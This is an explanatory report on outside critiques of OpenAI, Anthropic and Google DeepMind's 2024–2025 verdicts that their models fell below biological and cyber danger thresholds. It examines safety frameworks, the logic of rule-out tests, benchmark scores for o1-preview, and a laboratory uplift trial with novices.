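# Outside critiques of the evidence behind below-threshold biological and cyber verdicts, 2024–2025

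## Below-threshold verdicts and the outsiders who examined them

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, released a series of new models with below-threshold verdicts. A below-threshold verdict is a company's assurance that it tested a model and found that it fell short of certain dangerous capabilities. The capabilities at issue here are helping a person with little training to make a biological weapon, and carrying out serious cyber attacks or making them much cheaper. The companies published their verdicts with summaries of the tests, and several outside analysts who read the summaries found that the results often did not support the verdicts. Sometimes the analysts suspected that a model did have the capability in question, but more often they argued only that nobody outside the company could tell.

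### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a policy in which a company names dangerous capability levels in advance and sets out the safeguards each requires. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, introduced the concept in 2023, and twelve developers have since published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three revised their frameworks in the first half of 2025.

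A threshold is the capability level at which stronger safeguards become due. The disputed verdicts mostly concern the lowest threshold in each area. OpenAI calls its threshold "High" and has a "Critical" level above it. Anthropic's is CBRN-3, the initials standing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that reaches CBRN-3 must have the package of safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, and writers often use that name for the threshold too. In plain words, these are the levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025):

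| Company | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model gives someone with a basic relevant technical background enough extra help to create a known biological or chemical threat | High: the model removes a bottleneck on the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
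| Anthropic | CBRN-3: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it | None. Anthropic keeps the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks under "ongoing assessment" |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: the model significantly helps an actor with few resources to follow scientific protocols, so that the actor's ability to cause mass casualties rises substantially | Cyber autonomy 1: the model drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations. Cyber uplift 1: it cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more |

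All three biological thresholds describe much the same person, someone with a little scientific training and no weapons programme to draw on. The baselines vary more. OpenAI compares a model's help with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. For biology, Google DeepMind compares it with using no generative AI, but its baseline for cyber uplift is the AI technology of 2024. That cyber baseline is harder to exceed because help that 2024 models could already give an attacker does not count.

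None of the biological thresholds contains a number. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked companies' safety practices, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it is unclear whether OpenAI's High threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or 100% of them. A model could be well past the first of these levels and still far below the second.

The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in its grading sheets that Anthropic tracked cyber capabilities but had "no formal threshold" for them. So when Anthropic published cyber results for a new model, there was no written level to compare them with, and a bad result would not have automatically triggered any set of safeguards. Anthropic said it had not yet set a threshold because these capabilities might also help defenders,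 which could make stronger safeguards unnecessary.

OpenAI based its 2024 verdicts on its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), under which a model could reach "high" by enabling anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat, or by enabling an expert to develop a new one. The 2025 version kept only the first criterion for that level. Helping experts develop new threats now counts only at Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. The beta also required OpenAI to score each model before and after mitigations, and allowed release only if the post-mitigation score was "medium" or lower. A model that scored "high" before mitigations could therefore be released if the mitigations lowered its score enough.

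### What turns on a verdict

If OpenAI finds that a model has reached High in biology, it must have strong safeguards against misuse and tighter security in place before releasing the model. It must also compile a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. If a model's scores stay below levels OpenAI set in advance, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below High and recommend no further action.

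When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) that several of its biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It expected models to cross the threshold soon. Because the Safety Advisory Group had placed both models below High, the framework did not require a Safeguards Report. OpenAI voluntarily put significant mitigations in place.

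At Anthropic, a model below the threshold stays under the ASL-2 standard, which requires a usage policy, training against harmful answers, automated detection of misuse, and security that should stop most opportunistic thieves. Above the threshold, Anthropic has to show that its safeguards hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. It also has to protect the model's weights from criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. The weights are the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without the company's controls. Anthropic expects protecting the weights to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

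Unlike the other two, Anthropic also explicitly wrote a burden of proof into its policy. If it cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, it will act as though the model has crossed it. Inconclusive tests should therefore lead to the stronger safeguards, so the quality of the evidence matters more than it would under a rule that required proof of danger.

Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests with an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next round of testing. A model that crosses the alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If it reaches the dangerous level, the company has to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptably low, and an internal body must approve it before general release. Google DeepMind added that its adoption of these protocols may depend on whether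 other companies adopt similar ones.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said in July 2026 that all three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near specified danger thresholds.

Companies issued the below-threshold verdicts over a fairly short period. In biology, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reports that all three companies began to say during 2025 that their most powerful models might have dangerous capabilities. In cyber, OpenAI has since rated models including GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and in 2026 it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical.

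### How a company reaches a verdict

The public evidence for a verdict is in the system card or model card, the report a company publishes with a new model. The card for o3 and o4-mini covers four biology tests, two simulated networks for the models to attack, and more than 100 capture-the-flag exercises, which are computer security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string.

The biological thresholds describe uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. If people with internet access alone get a quarter of the way through a plan, and similar people who also have the model get halfway, the uplift is a factor of two. To measure uplift directly, a company needs to run an uplift trial with real people in both groups. Of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2025, only Anthropic had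 run one for biological weapons with its flagship model.

Most of the evidence comes from proxy tests, which use easier or safer tasks to stand in for the dangerous capability. OpenAI describes its automated tests as measures of "proxies", with "indicative thresholds" set in advance. One of the biology tests for o3 consists of 108 questions based on commonly published laboratory protocols. The test writers inserted a serious error into each protocol and described the resulting problem in the laboratory, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. A high score is relevant evidence, but it is not enough to determine whether the model could guide a novice through making a weapon.

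Each company sets the threshold, chooses and runs the tests, and interprets the results. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the leadership can accept or reject. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, then share it with the board and a separate trust. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the response plans. Outsiders sometimes take part. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave the American and British government testing institutes early access, and a security firm, Pattern Labs, ran its own cyber tests, but OpenAI still decided the verdict.

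OpenAI's framework commits it to publish, for major releases, the scope of its tests, the results for each category and its reasoning for the deployment decision, although it may redact or summarise where safety or intellectual property requires. Critics who complain that OpenAI's reasoning is missing are therefore holding the company to its own standard. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has no equivalent commitment. It describes sharing information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk, which excludes below-threshold results.

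### The critics

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and without funding, and in 2025 started a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) presents the main conclusions and covers the biological and cyber results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By September 2025 Stein-Perlman was no longer maintaining AI Lab Watch.

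Stein-Perlman was also unsure how much any of this mattered, and commented on the forum version of the essay that test results probably would not change companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. There is at least one counterexample. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

In late 2024, Luca Righetti, a researcher who works on AI and biological risk, reviewed the chemical and biological tests that OpenAI had published for its o1-preview model and argued that they did not clearly establish the company's below-threshold verdict.

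Ho and Berg (2025) wrote *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They examined the biological testing of eight companies, four of which had published nothing on the subject. They were more sceptical than Stein-Perlman in one respect, because they doubted that high scores show danger as well as that companies' reports show safety. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that this was still plausible and that Anthropic had been largely justified in taking precautions.

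SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, mainly grades companies' safety frameworks on how they identify risks, turn them into measurable thresholds, treat them and assign responsibility for them. Its work is more relevant to whether a threshold is well designed than to whether a given model was below it.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index covers both biological and cyber risks. Six outside experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, some of them about the tests in system cards. One panelist wrote that the reasoning that should link a test to a risk was usually missing. The institute could not check the companies' accounts and assumed that official reports were truthful.

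These five critics are not independent of one another. The institute took its analysis of safety frameworks from SaferAI and part of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch, and Ho and Berg thank Righetti for comments on their draft. All five also worked largely from the same few public documents. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, and the strength of their arguments depends on the figures in the system cards.

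Four objections come up repeatedly:

- Companies relied on tests of knowledge and troubleshooting where the threshold concerns uplift, and seldom explained how a score on one translates into the other.
- They often gave no pass mark, the score that would have counted as a sign of danger, or gave one without saying where it came from.
- They disclosed too little about elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, repeated attempts and other effort that went into bringing out what a model can do, so a low score might reflect a weak test setup.
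- Scores rose from one model to the next, in some cases past those of human experts, while the verdict stayed the same and the company did not say what result would have changed it.

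## What a test must show to rule out a dangerous capability

A company reaches a below-threshold verdict by watching a model fail at particular tasks and inferring that it would fail at the dangerous one too. It has to infer this because it cannot directly observe that a model is unable to do something. Each of the critics' objections is to some step in that inference.

### The rule-out argument

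A rule-out test is one whose clear failure would show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The argument from such a test runs as follows:

1. The test is clearly easier than the dangerous task, so any model that could do the dangerous task would pass the test.
2. The model clearly fails the test.
3. The company tested the model at full strength, with the tools, prompting and repeated attempts that a determined user could supply.
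4. Therefore the model cannot do the dangerous task.

If a model fails a task that any model with the dangerous capability could do, even under good conditions and after many attempts, then it lacks that capability. In the same way, someone who cannot swim one length of a pool, on a good day and after plenty of tries, cannot swim the English Channel.

A dangerous model could fail a test that is as hard as the dangerous task or that requires a skill the task does not. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds tests of AI capabilities, discussed this problem as "construct validity" in a 2025 call for proposals. Low scores on a good test should correspond to poor performance in the real world. It therefore preferred tests built from steps that a would-be attacker cannot avoid.

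The model must also clearly fail the test. A score close to that of human experts is not a failure, and a middling score is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent person would get.

Finally, a model can fail for reasons that a user could fix. When the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, the version they used had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their setup to help it recover from errors, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) warns that a version better optimised for tools might score higher on many of the tests.

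In practice no company can be certain of all three premises, so a model's failure on a test only makes danger less likely. How much less depends on how often a dangerous model would fail the same test. In an invented example, a company initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. It uses an easy test, which a dangerous model would fail 5% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time. If the model fails, the chance of danger drops to 3%. If the test were a poor match for the dangerous task, so that a dangerous model would fail it 30% of the time, the same failure would lower the chance only to 16%.

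Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. In the same example, a pass on the easy test raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 28%, because most harmless models also pass.

### Danger shown, safety shown, or neither

Testing can therefore have three outcomes. It can show that a model is dangerous, which requires a test so close to the dangerous task that success is hard to explain any other way. An example is an uplift trial in which novices with the model complete laboratory work that novices without it cannot. Testing can also show that a model is safe, if the model clearly fails a good rule-out test. Or it can show neither, which is common with question-and-answer tests once models become good at them.

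Two government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), wrote in their joint report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that multiple-choice tests are most informative when they show that a model knows far less than trained experts. Once a model reaches expert level, testers need other evidence, such as studies of people doing practical work in a laboratory. In a second joint report, on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported an inconclusive result. US AISI, which ran the published biology tests, said it remained uncertain how o1's biological capabilities might translate into real-world risks.

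A government institute can leave a result inconclusive, but a company about to release a model has to treat the model as either above or below the threshold. OpenAI's framework in 2024 had no burden of proof like Anthropic's, so an inconclusive result could become a below-threshold verdict.

A below-threshold verdict that lacks adequate evidence may still be true, because whether a model can help a novice make a weapon does not depend on how well the company tested it. If few models of a given generation have the capability, most below-threshold verdicts about that generation will be correct, including those that rest on poor evidence. A critic who shows that the evidence is inadequate has shown that the company does not know whether the model has the capability. The critic would need separate evidence to show that the verdict is wrong.

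### OpenAI's verdict on o1-preview

Luca Righetti's late-2024 analysis of o1-preview is the most detailed application of this reasoning to a single model. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 with the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), which rated the model "medium" for biological threats, one level below the threshold. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, had been rated "low".

OpenAI raised the rating because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In one test, 44 biology experts compared the model's answers with answers by other experts. They judged the model's answers more accurate in 72% of comparisons and easier to carry out in a laboratory in 74%. These figures are for a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

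OpenAI kept the rating below "high" on the grounds that making a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". Taken literally, this reason would apply to every chatbot, whatever its scores, since none can do physical laboratory work. But the "high" level concerned help that would enable a person with basic training to create a threat, and such a person can do the physical work but lacks experience. The relevant question is whether the model can coach a beginner through laboratory work and diagnose what has gone wrong. The experts judged its procedures easy to carry out, which is, if anything, a sign that it might.

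OpenAI offered three multiple-choice tests as evidence about laboratory skill. Righetti, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it. The model scores below come from OpenAI's card, and the expert scores, which the card omits, come from Righetti's analysis.

| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview before safety training | o1-preview after safety training | Final o1-preview | Human experts |
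|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 81% | about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | not stated | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | not reported | 60% |

OpenAI scored each model on the answer it gave most often in 32 tries. It also tested versions without safety training, which avoided a common source of misleading failures, because a model that refuses to answer looks the same in the results as one that doesn't know the answer.

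### ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA is the original, multiple-choice version of the protocol-repair test that OpenAI later used on o3. It is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology questions by the research organisation FutureHouse. Open Philanthropy, which employed Righetti at the time, had funded LAB-Bench.

Righetti thought this test was easy compared with real laboratory work, particularly since it was multiple choice. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence that o1-preview could not help a novice much. But the model's final version scored 81%, while FutureHouse's experts, who could search the internet, had scored about 79%. With 108 questions, the margin of error on the model's score is about 7 percentage points, so o1-preview may have been slightly better or slightly worse than the experts.

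Righetti also pointed to BioLP-bench, another troubleshooting test, for which OpenAI reported no results. Its author found that o1-preview scored 36%, compared with 17% for GPT-4o and an estimated 38% for experts.

The government results for o1, the successor to o1-preview, are a little more favourable to OpenAI. US AISI found that o1 appeared weaker than the experts on ProtocolQA. But the agency scored the test differently, counting single answers instead of the most common of many. It also gave the experts credit for a random guess wherever they had declined to answer, which raised the score the model had to match. The claim that o1-preview equalled experts therefore depends partly on the scoring. Even so, the rule-out argument requires the model to fail clearly, and scoring somewhat below experts with doctorates is not a clear failure.

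### The tacit knowledge test

OpenAI developed the second test with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. The questions cover things that published papers tend to leave out. OpenAI described the answers as known only to people who work in the field or have tried the procedure themselves. Righetti judged this test harder than ProtocolQA, though it was difficult to say how much harder without sample questions. A clear failure by the model could still have been decent evidence of safety.

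OpenAI wrote that o1-preview had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o. The scores were 69.1% and 66.7%, a 2.4-point difference that Righetti called pretty trivial. After safety training, o1-preview scored the same as GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say how many questions the test had, but even if it had as many as ProtocolQA, the difference would be well within the margin of error.

The verdict depends on how the model compares with people, so a comparison with GPT-4o could not have settled it. OpenAI says the test checks whether models can answer as well as experts, but it gave no expert score. Experts might score well below 100%. Righetti noted that only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, had uncontroversially correct answers. In the virology section of MMLU, another common test, only 43% of the questions were free of errors. If the Gryphon questions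 have similar flaws, 69% could already be an expert's score.

An average score can also hide differences between pathogens, which matter because a weapon-maker needs only one pathogen. A model that did very well on questions about one pathogen and badly on questions about another might score 69% overall.

### Cloning Scenarios and its margin of error

The third test, also from LAB-Bench, consists of questions about the results of multi-step experiments in copying and joining pieces of DNA. Experts typically took between 10 minutes and an hour per question, used specialised software, and got 60% right. Random guessing would get about 20%. o1-preview scored 39.4% before safety training, about halfway between guessing and the experts.

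Of the three tests, only this one has a visible gap between the model and the experts. The reliability of that gap depends on the number of questions. Righetti gave 41, but OpenAI's card and the government reports all list 33. The score of 39.4% also fits 33, since it equals 13 correct answers out of 33, and no whole number of correct answers out of 41 produces it.

The standard error is a measure of how much a score would typically vary if the test writers had drawn a different set of similar questions. For a proportion it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n the number of questions. Here that is the square root of 0.394 × 0.606 / 33, or about 8.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 23% to 56%. (With 41 questions it would be 24% to 54%, so the correction makes little difference.)

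If the experts' 60% is exact, there is still a gap, but its size is very uncertain. The measured difference is about 21 points, and the true one could be anywhere from 4 to 37. But the experts' score also has a sampling error. If that error is as large as the model's and independent of it, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points, and the 95% range for the gap runs from −3 to 44, which includes zero. This range is probably too wide, because questions that are hard for experts are often hard for models too, and shared difficulty reduces the error in the difference. A question-by-question comparison would give a better estimate. On the published figures, o1-preview was probably worse than the experts at these questions, but the size of the gap is unknown.

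Even if the gap were certain, the argument would be incomplete, because it is doubtful that Cloning Scenarios is easier than helping a novice. FutureHouse wrote the questions to test whether models can assist professional biologists, and made them deliberately tricky. Righetti pointed out that making some viruses might involve simpler cloning than the test does, and that some of the threats in question involve no cloning. A model could therefore do badly on the test and still give a novice useful guidance in the laboratory.

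OpenAI may also not have tested o1-preview at full strength. The experts had DNA software that the model lacked. When US AISI gave the model such tools, they had "no clear effect" on its cloning score, which supports OpenAI. But o1, released three months after o1-preview, reached about expert level with tools and a majority vote over 20 tries.

The experts could also break a problem into parts, while o1-preview had to answer in one go. A novice working with the model might break the problem up too, and might outperform the model alone. Righetti's example was an earlier OpenAI test of long biology questions, on which novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o alone seemed to score close to zero, though OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two measurements. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight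 and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed both experts and novices with the internet on computer-based biology tasks.

### The near-final model and the unfinished laboratory study

Most of the published scores are for a "near-final" version of the model, not the one OpenAI released. OpenAI reported that the final version showed "slight further improvements on several evaluations". It scored 8 points higher on ProtocolQA, which moved it from somewhat below the expert score to somewhat above it. Its success rate on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises almost tripled, from 2.5% to 7.3%. OpenAI gave no final scores for the two other biology tests. A gain of 8 points on Cloning Scenarios would have left the model at about 44%, still well short of 60%. No one knows the expert score on the tacit knowledge test, so it is impossible to say what such a gain would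 have meant there.

OpenAI was developing more direct laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It described ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios as an early indicator of success at laboratory tasks. The company released o1-preview before the laboratory work was complete and shared no preliminary results.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues), which appears to be the resulting paper, is dated October 2025, thirteen months after the release. Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary of its work with OpenAI describes non-experts learning, with guidance from AI, to engineer bacteria that produce insulin. The laboratory concluded that AI can improve novices' skills in complex experiments, for harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. Waiting for this evidence would have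 delayed the model by about a year, which no company would do lightly. But OpenAI could have described the verdict as provisional, and instead it wrote without qualification that the models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats".

### Righetti's conclusion and later evidence

None of the three tests supports every premise of the rule-out argument. ProtocolQA was easy enough to be a good rule-out test, but o1-preview passed it. Without an expert score, it is unclear whether the model passed the tacit knowledge test. On Cloning Scenarios it probably did worse than experts, but the test may be harder than the dangerous task. The three results together do not rule out the capability either, because a model could get all of these scores and still be able to coach a novice.

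OpenAI also reported that the model mostly failed at computer chores a laboratory assistant might do, such as looking up a record in a database or placing an order online. A novice can do these chores without help, so the failures are weak evidence that the model would coach a novice poorly.

Righetti concluded that the published tests did not settle whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of "high" risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Righetti did not claim that the model was dangerous, and praised OpenAI for setting out definitions, running tests and raising the rating to "medium". Righetti also noted that the criticism was possible only because OpenAI had published so much. Other companies released far less about their methods. The criticism is therefore somewhat unfair to OpenAI, since a company that published only its verdict would have given Righetti no evidence to examine.

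Righetti also suggested a modest improvement that a company could make without a laboratory, which was to forecast how much better its model might do as users learn to get more out of it. Anthropic had done this for Claude 3, estimating a 30% chance that the model would trigger at least one of its hard tests within three months, but OpenAI published no equivalent.

Later evidence suggests that OpenAI's verdict may well have been right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which had Righetti as one of its two senior authors, reported a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,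 without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

If models from mid-2025 gave novices no large advantage, o1-preview probably gave them none the year before. But the trial is inconclusive because so few people in either group finished. The 95% range for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut novices' chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but that range also includes no effect.

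## Whether biology question tests measure real help with weapons

Much of the evidence for the biological verdicts came from questions with fixed answers. In a June 2025 study of eight companies, Ho and Berg counted the tests in each company's most recent model card. Questions that a computer can mark automatically made up four of the ten biological tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of the four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of the five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta gave almost no details of its tests.

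The count weights every test equally, so it does not show how much each one influenced a verdict. Question tests are popular partly because they are the only kind that outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time, and because anyone can usually read some sample questions and judge what a score means.

### Three sets of questions

Three published sets of questions, or benchmarks, appeared most often in the model cards.

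The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical problems in virology experiments, such as working out why a procedure has failed. Of its 279 questions, 172 require interpreting an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, left out explicitly hazardous material, and tried to choose problems whose answers nobody could simply look up. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge of laboratory work.

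Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, the highest score when Ho and Berg wrote.

The low expert score partly reflects the marking. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to select all the correct ones and none of the others. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one independently, with a 74% chance of being right. The expert would get the whole question right only 22% of the time. Someone with an 85% chance on each statement would score 44%. o3's score was double the experts', but on these simplified assumptions its lead on each statement was only about 11 percentage points. Ho and Berg also noted that some questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

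ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios come from LAB-Bench, which also has multiple-choice questions on topics such as DNA sequences and scientific figures. Ho and Berg doubted that the errors planted in ProtocolQA's protocols resemble those people make in practice. They also pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct published protocol. The second criticism seems a little too strong, because a beginner with a correct protocol can still carry it out badly and would then need the kind of diagnosis that ProtocolQA tests.

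*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the third set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. It has several thousand four-option multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants considered how an attacker might proceed, then wrote questions on knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or that someone would need to learn first. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive material before publication. One of the benchmark's main purposes was to help researchers test methods of deleting hazardous knowledge from a model.

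Ho and Berg considered VCT by far the most informative of the three tests about real-world danger, because it covers practical knowledge that would matter to someone trying to make a virus. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general. Many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz, and doing well in a quiz doesn't show that a person would be useful in a laboratory.

### What a high score means

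A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the published biology benchmarks. By June 2025, they clearly outscored the experts on most of them, and Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated.

Ho and Berg noted that a low score on such a test is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous. Li and colleagues had already warned that a model with a high score on WMDP may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the right sequence of steps. As models improved, the tests therefore stopped providing reassurance, but they did not provide clear evidence of danger.

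Anthropic called VCT saturated in its report on Claude 4 because the model had exceeded the expert score. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since even the best model got more than half the questions wrong. They are right that VCT could still rank models, but it could no longer support a below-threshold verdict for a model that had outscored virologists in their own specialties.

High scores on several benchmarks add less evidence than one might expect. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), noted that models' scores appear highly correlated across subjects. High scores on VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP may therefore all reflect the same general ability.

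Test writers can respond with harder questions. *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces a successor to LAB-Bench, reports that models had overtaken people on the original cloning questions. The new version requires a complete experimental design, which software checks. Models can fail again on harder tests, but those failures may be less informative, as with Cloning Scenarios.

### Skill, equipment and materials

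Some sceptics object that question tests make models look more dangerous than they are. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that attackers usually need information only at an early stage. They must still produce and release the biological agent, which takes specialist training, a well-equipped laboratory and suitable materials. The paper cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Several of the team worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, and others came from universities and an independent research institute.

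Peppin and colleagues also reviewed the existing uplift studies. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't give enough detail to judge whether it was significant. An earlier study, in which students with no scientific training got worrying help from chatbots, had no internet-only group for comparison. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack.

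That conclusion is stronger than the studies support. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, and these measured information and planning, using models from 2024 or earlier. But Peppin and colleagues were right that no published study had connected better information to success in the later stages.

Ho and Berg considered two versions of the objection. The first concerns hands-on skill, the part of tacit knowledge that people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words. Multiple-choice questions generally don't test it, and neither do uplift trials in which people only write plans. Ho and Berg accepted this but thought sceptics somewhat overstated its importance. Virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses do not seem to treat hands-on skill as a much greater obstacle than other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge can be put into words, and a model that does well on VCT evidently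 has a good deal of it.

The other version is that virology laboratories are expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg found that companies' tests covered this marginally at best. They replied, without claiming to have settled either point, that many people already have access to such facilities and that an attacker might not always need them.

How much these obstacles matter also depends on whether the question is about the total risk or the model's contribution to it. In an invented example, a person has a 10% chance of finding and understanding the right information, a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work, and a 10% chance of obtaining the equipment and materials. If the three are independent, the chance of overcoming all of them is 0.05%. A model that doubles the first chance also doubles the total, to 0.1%. That is still low, as Peppin and colleagues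 would expect, but the companies' thresholds are about how much a model helps. The objection is stronger if the chances are not independent, because the people who need a chatbot to understand the information may be the same people who would fail in the laboratory. In that case, the model would add very few successful attackers.

Ho and Berg did not regard the tests as strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, because the tests omit much of the real task and companies disclose little about many of them. But models did well even on questions about practical laboratory problems, so the tests did not rule out that possibility either. Under Anthropic's policy, that uncertainty is enough to require stronger safeguards. A company that waits for positive evidence of danger could cite the same results and release its model without those safeguards.

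### The trial with 153 novices

Ho and Berg thought answering the sceptics would probably require experiments in a physical laboratory. Hong and colleagues began one later that month, the largest public trial of its kind. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. This makes them fairly similar to the people described in the companies' thresholds.

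Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no instruction in laboratory work. The tasks used harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. Participants knew only the goal of each task, and had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

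The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two other tasks tested basic measurement skills. The success rates below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published. A ratio above 1 means the group with AI models did better.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
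| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

Every range includes 1, so none of these results shows a clear effect, though there are some signs of a modest one. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference is statistically significant on its own (P = 0.025), but Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which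 makes an isolated positive result less convincing.

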